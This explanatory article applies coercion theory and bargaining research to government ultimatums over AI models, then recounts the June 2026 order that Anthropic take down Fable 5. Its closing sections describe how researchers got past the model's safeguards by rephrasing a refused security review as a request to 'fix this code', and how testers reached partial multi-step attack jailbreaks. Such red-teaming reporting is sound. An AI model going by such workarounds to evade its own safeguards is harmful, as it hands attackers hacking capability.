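# Ultimatums demanding that a developer disable, transfer or hand over a dangerous AI model

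## What is a deadline demand over an AI model?

A government tells an AI company to take its newest model offline within 90 minutes. If the company refuses, the government will restrict who may use the model and where.

A deadline demand is an ultimatum about an AI model, sent to whoever controls it, such as a company or a state. The sender may want the model switched off, placed in someone else's custody or handed over.

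In the study of diplomacy, "ultimatum" has a fairly exact meaning. George and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* lists three components of a full ultimatum: a specific demand, a time limit for compliance and a threat of punishment for refusal. The demanding side issues the ultimatum, and the target receives it. Demir's *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (2026) reports all three components in a call that the AI developer Anthropic received in June 2026. Officials' version of that day, in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), puts more weight on hours of failed persuasion.

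A fourth component, often unstated, is the assurance, a spoken or implied promise that complying will avert the punishment. A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if the target believes this promise. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a man who warns that he will shoot if someone takes another step. The warning works because it implies that he will not shoot if the other person stops.

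The assurance also has to cover what happens after the target complies. Schelling points out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that the target may need to be told what the demanding side does not want. An AI developer deciding whether to switch off a model will ask whether the penalty might come even if it complies, and whether the other side will demand the model itself a week later.

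### Compellence and deterrence

Ultimatums are among the threats that scholars call coercion. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, traces the modern study of the subject to Schelling's book, which divided coercion into deterrence (using a threat to keep someone from acting) and compellence (using a threat to make someone act or undo an action). Schelling proposed the term "compellence" because English had no good word for it. A government is practicing deterrence when it warns developers not to release models above some level of hacking ability, and compellence when it orders one developer to withdraw a model already on sale. A deadline demand is nearly always an attempt to compel.

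A demand to halt a training run already under way is a borderline case of compellence. Schelling thought that demanding a stop to an ongoing activity raises the same timing problem as other compellence, because the target has to change course and someone has to set a deadline. If the activity is discrete, though, there is no need to argue about how much of it must stop.

Deterrent and compellent threats differ most plainly in timing. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and whoever makes it hopes never to carry it out. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the target has no reason to act today rather than tomorrow. The deadline can be neither too short nor too long, as Schelling wrote: "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary."

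Most scholars consider compellence harder than deterrence, and Schelling's reasons apply well to AI models. He began with who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road has already done everything his threat requires, and the oncoming driver decides whether there will be a crash. An oncoming driver who wants the road cleared must drive too fast to stop, while still leaving the parked driver time to move. Making the threat more extreme does not solve this problem. Schelling recalled a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, until the mate laughs and points out that a dead man cannot tell him. Similarly, a government that needs a developer's engineers to operate a model has trouble making a credible threat to ruin the developer.

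Compellent demands also tend to be vaguer than deterrent ones. "Stop where you are" needs no explanation, while "go back" leaves open how far. "Make the model safe" is similarly open-ended, and "take it offline" much less so. Obedience to a compellent demand is also easier to see. China never had to admit that American threats kept it from attacking Quemoy, a disputed island off its coast, but the Soviet Union could not pretend in 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. A developer that withdraws its flagship product hours after a phone call has the same difficulty as the Soviet Union, with customers, employees and investors watching.

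It is also hard to make the assurance believable. A deterred party sees the assurance confirmed each day it holds back and suffers no harm, but a party told to retreat a mile has no such evidence that it won't be told to retreat another. Schelling could suggest little beyond a long record of keeping one's word, and few governments have yet had time to build such a record in dealings over AI.

Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, adds a psychological explanation for why compellence should be harder than deterrence. It draws on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. People give more weight to losses than to equal gains, and they take bigger gambles to avoid a loss. A deterred party gives up a possible gain, but a compelled party has to accept a loss and may run serious risks to escape it. What feels like a loss depends on the party's reference point, which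 may differ from the present state of affairs and does not always shift as soon as circumstances do. By this reasoning, a developer that has announced a launch date might experience a blocked launch as a loss too, even though no customer has used the model. The theory does not establish how often compellence succeeds, which requires historical evidence.

### Four degrees of pressure

Alexander George, the political scientist who developed the theory in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, preferred the term "coercive diplomacy" and avoided "compellence". He meant the defensive use of threats, often together with concessions, to persuade an opponent to stop or reverse something it has begun. He used "blackmail" for threats that aim to make a victim give up something of value. Levy doubts that the two can be reliably distinguished, since the parties will disagree about who is defending and who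 is attacking. This would probably happen in an AI dispute, because the demanding side would see itself as answering a danger that the developer created, while the developer would see an attack on a lawful product.

George's scale of variants is more useful here. The variants differ in how much of the full ultimatum they contain, and the last column applies each one to an imaginary developer.

| Variant | What it contains | A message to a developer |
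| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ultimatum | An explicit demand, deadline and threat | "Take the model offline by 2:30 p.m. or we will restrict its use." |
| Tacit ultimatum | The same parts, with at least one left implicit | "Take the model offline. We are drafting the restrictions now." |
| Try and see | A demand with no explicit deadline or threat | "We want the model offline." Officials then wait for the reply before deciding on anything else. |
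| Gradual turning of the screw | A demand with a threat, stated at the outset, to add pressure step by step | "Each month that the model stays up, we will cancel another contract." |

A tacit ultimatum differs from a try-and-see approach in what the target can infer. Between states, a military alert can convey urgency as effectively as a stated deadline. George's example of the try-and-see approach was American policy in Bosnia in early 1993, when the Clinton administration backed its demands by alluding to air strikes and calling for tougher sanctions. Governments shift from one variant to another during a crisis, sometimes unintentionally. The full ultimatum is the starkest of the four variants, but George warned against assuming that the form of a threat determines whether it works. He put more weight on what the demanding side asks for and how much each side cares about it.

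### What a model is, and what the target gives up

The demands someone can make over an AI model depend on what the model physically is. Training produces a very large collection of numbers called the model weights, which RAND, an American research organisation, defines as all the parameters that a model learns from its training data. The weights are stored in an ordinary computer file. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, written when Anthropic had about 300 employees, described the file for the company's Claude model as terabyte-sized, small enough to fit on a portable hard drive.

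To put a model into service, a company loads copies of this file onto servers with specialised chips. A user's request goes to one of those servers, which computes an answer from the weights and sends it back. The user never receives the file, but anyone who has a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

A shutdown order sent to one company may require others to act, because a widely used model is available through several companies. Customers can reach the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* through Anthropic's own platform or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google manages part of the service on its cloud.

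Disabling a model means stopping it from running or being used. The mildest way is to refuse users' requests and leave everything else in place. A developer can go further by clearing the weights from its servers but keeping a copy in storage, or by deleting every copy. A shutdown is easy to undo if a copy remains. For example, Anthropic suspended two models on June 12, 2026 and restored access on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). After deleting every copy, the developer would have to train the model again.

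Transferring a model means putting it in the custody of a third party, such as a neutral country or an international body. A computer moves a file to another machine by copying it and then erasing the original. If the original is not erased, both the developer and the custodian have the model. A custodian without suitable servers could store the model but not run it, which may appeal to both sides. The custodian can later send the file back, but it cannot easily show that it kept no copy.

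Handing over a model means giving the party that made the demand either the weights or control over how the model is used. A developer that accepts a government's terms of use still has the weights, and a later agreement or court ruling can change the terms. Delivering the weights cannot be undone, because the recipient could return one copy and keep others. SecurityWeek notes that a thief can take a model's weights without altering the original file, and the owner may never know. A copy made by an authorised recipient is just as hard to trace.

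A handover also reduces the danger behind the demand less than it might seem to, because two parties can then run the model instead of one, unless the developer deletes its own copies. Demanding a handover is closer to what George called blackmail than demanding a shutdown is, because the demanding side gains something valuable for itself. So a developer would probably resist it harder.

A shutdown is easier for the developer to accept if it can switch the model back on later, but this also makes the shutdown less satisfactory to the side demanding it, because the threat could return. Schelling made the general point that when compliance means not resuming an activity, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can repeat. Deleting the model would solve this if the developer could prove that no copy survived, but proving that is itself a technical problem.

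### A company at home, a rival abroad

A government confronting a company under its own laws has options well short of force. It can require a licence and later drop the requirement, as the US Commerce Department did in 2026 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company can go to court. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026 after the government labelled it a national security threat, the Miami Herald (2026) reports. A company can also comply while objecting. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced compliance but argued that any power to block a model should rest on a transparent process set out in statute.

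Courts can strengthen the assurance because a judge can hold a government to the terms of its own order, so a company that complies need not rely entirely on officials' goodwill. It is less clear how much this protects a company facing a deadline measured in minutes, since even an emergency hearing takes time to arrange.

No such authority exists between states. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a government above governments, and *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) treats diplomacy as bargaining under it. A state that wants a rival's model shut down has no licence to revoke and no court that can enforce the order. It can offer concessions or threaten sanctions, sabotage or military action, and the rival can respond in kind. It also can't count on one person to order the shutdown. A company's chief executive can have a model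 taken offline the same day, but Schelling observed that coercing a government may require a shift of power among its factions.

No state is publicly known to have issued a deadline demand over a rival state's AI model. Any account of such a demand therefore relies on theory, simulations and past crises over other weapons. The American confrontations of 2026 are better documented, but they took place under a shared legal system, which two rival states would not have.

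Both settings raise three questions. The first is what combination of demand, deadline, threat and assurance leads a target to comply. The second is whether the dispute will escalate, since either side may respond with a more severe threat, a heavier penalty or force, and a deadline can rush that decision. The third is how the demanding side can verify what the target has and whether it has complied, which is difficult because the owner could have copied the model before deleting it.

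## How do a deadline and a choice of options bring a developer to comply?

A developer that refuses a demand with a deadline risks punishment. If it complies, it gives something up for certain, and the demanding side may still punish it or make further demands. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro reduce the target's decision to how likely punishment is if it resists and how likely restraint is if it complies.

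Written as an inequality, the developer prefers an option to refusal when

c + b × L < p × S

On the left-hand side, c is what the developer would lose by carrying out the option, b is the chance that the demanding side then breaks its assurance, and L is what the developer would lose if that happened. On the right, p is the chance that refusal brings the punishment and S is its severity. If there are several options, the developer works out the left-hand side for each and compares the lowest with p × S.

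All of these are the developer's own estimates. A government may fully intend to act, but if the developer puts p at 0.1, the threat will have little effect. The two sides' estimates can also differ because each knows things that the other doesn't. Such gaps in information are a standard explanation of why wars start.

A hypothetical developer expects a 70% chance of a punishment that would cost it $100 million.

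| Response | Cost of the option itself | Expected cost of punishment or a broken assurance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 70 |
| Disable the model | 60 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 70 |
| Transfer it to a custodian | 40 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 55 |
| Hand it over | 80 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 105 |

These numbers are based on two assumptions. The first is that a custodian would let some paid use continue, which makes transfer cheaper than a shutdown. The second is that a government holding the weights would be the most tempted to ask for more. The developer chooses transfer, at 55.

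Now suppose that arranging custody takes two weeks and the deadline is 90 minutes away. Transfer is no longer possible, and handing the model over was never attractive, so the developer is left to choose between disabling it and refusing. Both options score 70, so something as small as the tone of a phone call could decide which one the developer chooses.

With the same figures, the developer complies when custody is an option if it puts the chance of punishment above 55%. If disabling the model is the only option, that chance has to exceed 70%. A demand for the weights alone fails even if punishment is certain, because the developer would lose 105 by complying and only 100 by being punished. At a 70% chance of punishment, that demand would work only if the developer stood to lose more than 150 from the punishment.

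The demanding side can also break the tie between disabling and refusal by making refusal worse or disabling better. Raising the developer's perceived chance of punishment from 70% to 75% adds 5 to the expected loss from refusing. Lowering its perceived chance of a broken assurance from 20% to 10% takes 5 off the expected loss from complying. The second change may well be easier, and it does not require a bigger threat.

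The inequality's weakest assumption is probably that the developer will choose the option with the lowest average loss. Every number in the table is a loss, and prospect theory predicts that people who face only losses will gamble. Transfer means losing 40 for certain and possibly 90, while refusal carries a 30% chance of losing nothing. Some chief executives would take that chance, even though the average loss is higher.

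### Why offer more than one way to comply?

The main argument for offering a choice is that the developer knows how burdensome each option is and the demanding side doesn't. In the example, the developer would have refused if the government had guessed wrong and asked only for the weights. By listing three options, the government gets compliance without having to guess.

Negotiation researchers have studied a similar tactic called "multiple equivalent simultaneous offers". A negotiator presents several packages at once, each worth about the same to the negotiator, and lets the other side pick. In experiments that Geoffrey Leonardelli and colleagues published in 2019, people who opened this way did better for themselves than people who opened with a single package. The recipients tended to see the choice as a more sincere attempt to reach a deal. But those were ordinary negotiations, where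 someone who walks away loses the deal. A developer that walks away from a demand with a deadline risks punishment, so a choice may create less goodwill.

It is also harder to make the options "equivalent" when they concern an AI model. Disabling, transferring and handing over a model leave different amounts of danger, and the developer will pick the option that costs it least, which may well be the one that leaves most of the danger in place. For a government worried about theft of the weights, for example, custody might create a second site to guard. The government could require the developer to delete its copies after the transfer, but if this condition raises the cost of transfer from 40 to 60, the total becomes 75, and transfer is now worse for the developer than refusing.

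A choice of options can help the developer save face, because its executives can tell staff and investors that they chose the arrangement rather than simply obeyed an order. This lowers c in the inequality.

The government can also learn from the developer's answer. If the developer picks custody over a shutdown, it probably cares more about keeping the model in use than about having sole control of it. If it rejects custody on terms that would preserve most of its revenue, the government might suspect another motive, perhaps a reluctance to let outsiders examine the model.

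Offering options also has drawbacks. A developer told that any of three outcomes is acceptable may wonder whether officials would accept a milder fourth, or whether they disagree among themselves. If these doubts lower its estimate of the chance of punishment from 70% to 50%, its expected loss from refusing falls to 50, below the 55 from transferring the model, so offering the options has given it a reason to refuse.

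A list of options also makes partial compliance easier. When the only demand is to take the model offline by 2:30 p.m., it is clear at 2:31 whether the developer has complied. With three options, the developer can open talks with a custodian an hour before the deadline and ask for more time. The government must then either punish a company that seems to be cooperating or extend the deadline. One remedy is to name a default in advance, so that the developer must disable the model if it has not completed another option by the deadline.

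### Threats joined to offers

A government can also add a reward for complying. Philosophers call a threat combined with an offer a "throffer". Hillel Steiner introduced the word in print in the mid-1970s, after thinking about a line in *The Godfather* where a gangster calls a threat an offer.

Steiner compared each proposal with the normal course of events, meaning what would have happened without the proposal. Accepting an offer leaves the recipient better off than normal, and declining it changes nothing. Complying with a threat leaves the recipient worse off than normal, and refusing leaves them even worse off. Complying with a throffer leaves the recipient better off than normal, and refusing leaves them worse off than normal. "Switch off this model and we will buy your next one for every federal agency, or keep it running and lose your export licence" might be a throffer, if the contract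 is worth more than the model.

In Steiner's account, the recipient responds only to how much worse refusing is than complying. In the example that gap is 15, the difference between transfer at 55 and refusal at 70. The government could widen it to 35 by paying the developer 20 to accept custody, or by raising the perceived chance of punishment from 70% to 90%. By Steiner's reasoning, both would work equally well. They may differ in practice, because a stronger threat can make the developer more afraid of what will happen after it complies. The developer may also doubt that a promised payment will come, but the government can avoid this problem by paying in advance.

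Robert Stevens objected to Steiner's definition with the example of someone who demands a cow in exchange for a handful of beans, on pain of death. The owner would rather keep the cow, so both outcomes are worse than normal, yet Stevens thought this was plainly a throffer. He proposed instead that a throffer makes complying more attractive than it would otherwise have been, and refusing less attractive. A developer would nearly always prefer that the government leave it alone, so if the government demands a shutdown and pays part of the cost, the demand is a threat under Steiner's definition but a throffer under Stevens's.

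A bare choice between disabling, transferring and handing over the model is not an offer under either test. A third philosopher, Michael Rhodes, gives the example of a blackmailer who wants $10,000 to withhold information that would lead to the victim's arrest. The victim has two options but would have no reason to pay without the threat. Likewise, an assurance promises only that the developer will escape the penalty. A government that wants to add an offer has to promise something else, such as money, contracts or a faster review of the developer's next model.

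Rhodes also points out that when someone accepts a throffer, it is difficult or even impossible to tell whether they did so because of the threat or the offer. A government that has used both therefore learns little about which one to use next time.

### What a deadline adds

Without a deadline, a developer can answer every demand with a request for another meeting. Negotiators often stall in the hope that delay will make the other side give in, and a time limit takes that hope away. Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases* illustrates this with a labour dispute in American basketball. National Basketball Association team owners locked out their players at the end of June 1998, and both sides lost hundreds of millions of dollars over six months of talks. The owners then announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless the players agreed by January 7, 1999. The date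 was largely arbitrary, but the two sides settled early on the morning of January 6, on terms that strongly favoured the owners.

The owners' deadline worked partly because they had announced it. If they had kept it secret, the players could have expected the talks to drag on. Similarly, a government that names a date in public gives the developer reason to raise its estimate of p, since officials would be embarrassed to let the date pass. But that embarrassment also makes it harder to extend the deadline if, say, new tests suggest that the model is less dangerous than officials thought.

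Whether to extend a deadline depends on why the other side has stopped making concessions. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, model negotiations in which delay hurts the parties and makes them more forthcoming with what they know. A deadline can lead to stalling, where the players stop making concessions for a time and resume at the end, or to deadlock, where they stop for good. Extending the deadline hurts the players when they are stalling and helps them when they are deadlocked. But a government that has heard nothing from a developer for an hour can't easily tell whether the executives are waiting for the last minute or have given up on a deal.

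Whose deadline comes first also matters. Suppose each side must settle by a certain date, knows only its own date, and loses everything by missing that date. Game theorists have shown that fully rational bargainers would wait until the earlier date, when the side that has reached its limit concedes everything. The side making the demand may therefore be in a weaker position than its stated deadline suggests if it has its own reason to hurry, such as an election or an expected attack.

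A short deadline limits what the developer can do to prepare. Given two weeks, it could file a lawsuit, find political allies, move some of its business abroad or copy the weights to another site. If these steps cut the punishment's damage from 100 to 50, the developer would lose only 35 by refusing, less than under any of the three options. A short deadline also prevents the developer from comparing its options. Experiments on time-limited offers to shoppers suggested that firms gain from such offers mainly because buyers can't compare them with others in the market, not because hurried buyers become less rational.

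Complying also takes time, which works against the side making the demand. Someone has to reach and persuade a person with the authority to switch off the model. Engineers may want to know whether the reported danger is real and whether the proposed remedy would remove it. Customers who have built the model into their own systems need warning, or those systems may fail. Rushing raises the cost of each step. In the example, if a rushed shutdown raises the cost of disabling from 60 to 65, the developer goes from a tie to refusing.

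Abramson, a law professor, recommends that negotiators under severe time pressure decide which information is essential, build rapport quickly, pick the best available shortcut and work out in advance what they will do if there is no deal. Knowing their alternative helps them avoid accepting terms they will regret. For an AI developer, this would mean deciding before any ultimatum arrives who can order a shutdown, how long one takes and which penalties the company could survive.

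The demanding side can reduce the conflict between speed and preparation by splitting the deadline. It could require a temporary pause within hours and a final choice within two weeks. If the developer loses 10 from the pause and 55 from custody, as before, its total loss is 65, which is still less than it would lose by refusing. The plan works only if the developer believes that the pause will end on schedule. The developer could also copy the weights during the two weeks, so the plan better suits a government worried about public use of the model than one worried about hidden copies.

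### Deadlines in the laboratory

Agreements tend to bunch just before a deadline. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker documented this "deadline effect" in 1988. In their experiments, pairs of people had a fixed time to divide the chances of winning a prize and got nothing if they failed to agree. The bunching held up much better than other features of the outcome when the bargaining conditions changed. Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In one sample of cases from the early 1980s, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

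One theory attributes the delay to optimism. Each side expects its bargaining position to improve, so neither gives way until the deadline. In that model the delay disappears when the parties don't know exactly when the deadline will fall and can make offers very frequently. A vague date might therefore get the demanding side an earlier answer, but it also loses the benefit of public commitment.

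An experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015 directly measured how often people fail to agree at all, which bunching does not show. In pairs, 360 students played department heads who had to divide a salary budget. Each student first took a quiz of 50 general-knowledge questions. The experimenters then told each pair who had scored higher, and that in the past the better performer had received 14,000 points and the other 7,000. The new budget was either 15,000 or 27,000 points, depending on the roll of a die. The pairs therefore had two rival ideas of a fair split, two-thirds to one-third and half each. They bargained once, by computer, and earned nothing from the bargaining if they missed the deadline.

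| Time to agree | Pairs that failed to agree |
| --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 4.5% |
| 90 seconds | 31.4% |
| 45 seconds | 38.1% |

Even with 45 seconds, the students exchanged several offers and counter-offers, so they had not simply run out of time to type. Time pressure increased breakdowns most when a pair's first proposals were far apart, and it only slightly changed the terms of the agreements that pairs did reach. If this carries over to developers, a shorter deadline makes a breakdown more likely, especially when the two sides start far apart, and does little to improve the terms.

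Most earlier experiments suggest the opposite. A pooled analysis of them, *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), found that high time pressure made concessions and agreements more likely. The effect on how people negotiated was stronger when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and weaker when the opponent was inflexible. By these standards, an ultimatum over an AI model is an unpromising case for time pressure, because the side making the demand is inflexible almost by definition and the arrangements for custody or a shutdown can be complicated.

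The ultimatum game is perhaps the closest laboratory parallel to a deadline demand. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Matthias Sutter, Martin Kocher and Sabine Strauss (2003) found that responders rejected about 60% of offers under time pressure, compared with 20% when they had plenty of time. Apparently haste made people more willing to punish an offer they disliked, even at their own expense. The difference disappeared when people played repeatedly with new partners, but that is only mildly reassuring because most developers would be facing their first deadline demand.

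Don Moore, a psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, found that even experienced negotiators expected a deadline binding both sides to hurt their own side and help the other, the Program on Negotiation reports. For the same reason, people under time pressure tend to hide it. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment that varied how much time pressure negotiators faced, whether the other side knew of it, and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Negotiators gained by revealing their final deadlines, whether their alternatives were good or bad. So a government that has to act by a certain hour, for instance because it expects an attack, would probably do better to say so.

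However, correcting people's beliefs about deadlines may not change what they do. In *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, experimenters removed this bias from some pairs before all the pairs negotiated under a tight deadline. The pairs without the bias started with limits that were closer together, but they didn't reach deals more often or agree on different prices.

### Will complying end the matter?

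The remaining term in the inequality is the fear of a broken assurance, which scholars after Schelling studied far less than threats. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) argues that a coercer must convince its target that the punishment depends on what the target does. A target that doubts this expects to be punished whether or not it complies. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) adds that making a threat more credible can make the assurance less credible. This could help explain why strong states get their way by coercion only about a third of the time.

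Some threats work without an explicit assurance. In the model presented in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful because they help a state get a better deal, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A developer that already believes a government's aims are limited may need no further promise.

Cebul and colleagues trace the conflict between threats and assurances to the challenger's power. A powerful challenger loses little by punishing, so its threats are believable. The same power lets it easily make another demand later, which makes its assurances less believable. In the invented example, suppose that a show of strength raises the perceived chance of punishment from 70% to 80% and the perceived chance of a broken assurance from 20% to 50%. The developer now expects to lose 80 by refusing and 85 by disabling the model, so the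 stronger threat leads it to refuse.

The researchers tested the idea in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents acted as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or had pressed for more.

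Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the assurance less believable, by about 0.2 points. Superiority still reduced resistance overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

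That balance could reverse when a company faces its own government. The typical survey respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more convincing. A company usually has little doubt that its own government can hurt it, so a further show of strength might mostly add fear of what comes next. The survey is modest evidence for this, since its respondents were members of the public reading a short story about islands. China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in how much they trusted its assurance.

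Historical examples are harder to interpret. In 2002 and 2003 the United States demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but would not promise that he could stay in power if he did. Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, repeatedly sought and received assurances against regime change before dismantling his nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against him, which arguably broke those assurances and could lead later targets to distrust similar ones.

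Scholars disagree about why targets resist when they expect more demands. Todd Sechser argues that they fight to earn a reputation for toughness, which might deter the next demand. Cebul and colleagues think it is enough that targets expect intolerable demands whatever they do, and so see nothing to gain by giving way. A developer worried about its reputation might yield more readily in private, where other governments can't see it, but secrecy would do little to persuade one that expects the same officials to return with more demands.

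Demands over AI models may be especially prone to this problem. Cebul and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that assurances matter most when future disputes are likely to resemble the present one, because a concession now shows how the target would behave later. A developer that releases a new model every few months could face nearly the same demand again within a year. Its government could make an assurance more believable by naming the model concerned, publishing the test that would end the restriction, and keeping to both when the next model appears.

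## What happened when the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June 2026?

Anthropic faced a real choice of this kind on June 12, 2026, three days after it launched two versions of a new model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in important software. Both versions run on the same weights, but Fable 5 has a layer of safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks, above all classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations for topics such as hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

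A lot depended on that layer, because the model behind it was very good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published at launch, describes a test in which models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Someone who completely "jailbroke" Fable 5, by finding prompts that got past its safeguards, would therefore gain abilities the public did not otherwise have. In its launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule this out, and said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly.

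### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard about it almost by accident. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to him the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

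Reporting by Axios and Anthropic's own statement give the following sequence for Friday.

| Time on June 12 (Eastern) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official. |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government calls and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes with the models still running. |
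| 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives, imposing export controls. |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access. |

Lutnick also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that day at President Trump's direction. According to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Lutnick said that Anthropic had to resolve the problem fast and warned that a letter imposing sweeping export controls was coming. Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

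### Did Anthropic refuse?

Officials and people close to the company disagree about most of what happened before the letter. Axios, Herrera and Nolan, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* report their accounts.

| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The demand | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model. | Take the models down within 90 minutes. |
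| Explanation | Officials raised their concerns and the company brushed them off. | The caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. |
| Access to executives | The company said that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes. |
| Response | The company declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. | The company never refused to fix anything. |

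The two accounts of Anthropic's response conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic left the models running past the deadline and argued that the flaw was minor. An official who had asked for a fix or a withdrawal could fairly call that a refusal, while Anthropic could just as fairly say that it had turned down a shutdown and that nobody had yet shown it what to fix.

Anthropic's claim that it had no details needs some qualification. The company said that evening that the government had offered only verbal evidence, but by then it had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. Amazon had also contacted it directly. Anthropic therefore had a good idea of the problem by the end of the day. It is less clear whether anyone there had, at 1 p.m., connected Amazon's finding with an unspecified national security threat.

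If officials did offer Anthropic a choice between fixing the models and withdrawing them, the deadline was almost certainly too short for a fix, since the one the government eventually accepted took more than two weeks. Within 90 minutes Anthropic could only withdraw the models or refuse, much like the imaginary developer that had no time to arrange custody.

The two sides also had little trust in each other. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute. Officials had recently approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive access to an earlier Mythos model. The company then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when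 the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic may have seen the warning as a reversal by the government. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the June 9 launch several times and heard no objection. Fox Business's sources said officials had made clear that the launch would be the first test of a new executive order, which set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. An official who saw the launch as a test would expect the company to defer to a warning, while the company might reasonably have thought it had already cooperated by giving notice.

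### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report after Anthropic sent it to her. She describes the report's experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

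Moussouris regards this as routine defensive work. People who maintain software need a model to find a flaw, fix it and check the fix, and she argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company then tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

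Dozens of security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter on June 15, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of how defenders already use AI than of what Amazon found.

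The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had more worrying interim findings, which Anthropic published in Fable 5's system card. Within a few hours of attacking the launch version of the model's safeguards, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack using software tools, but they could not yet get it to complete long attacks reliably. The institute cautioned that its testing window had been short and that the time its testers took was not a measure of how robust the safeguards were.

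Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, posted on June 9 that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) suggested that this progress might have prompted the order, but also noted a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's finding had alarmed the Commerce Department.

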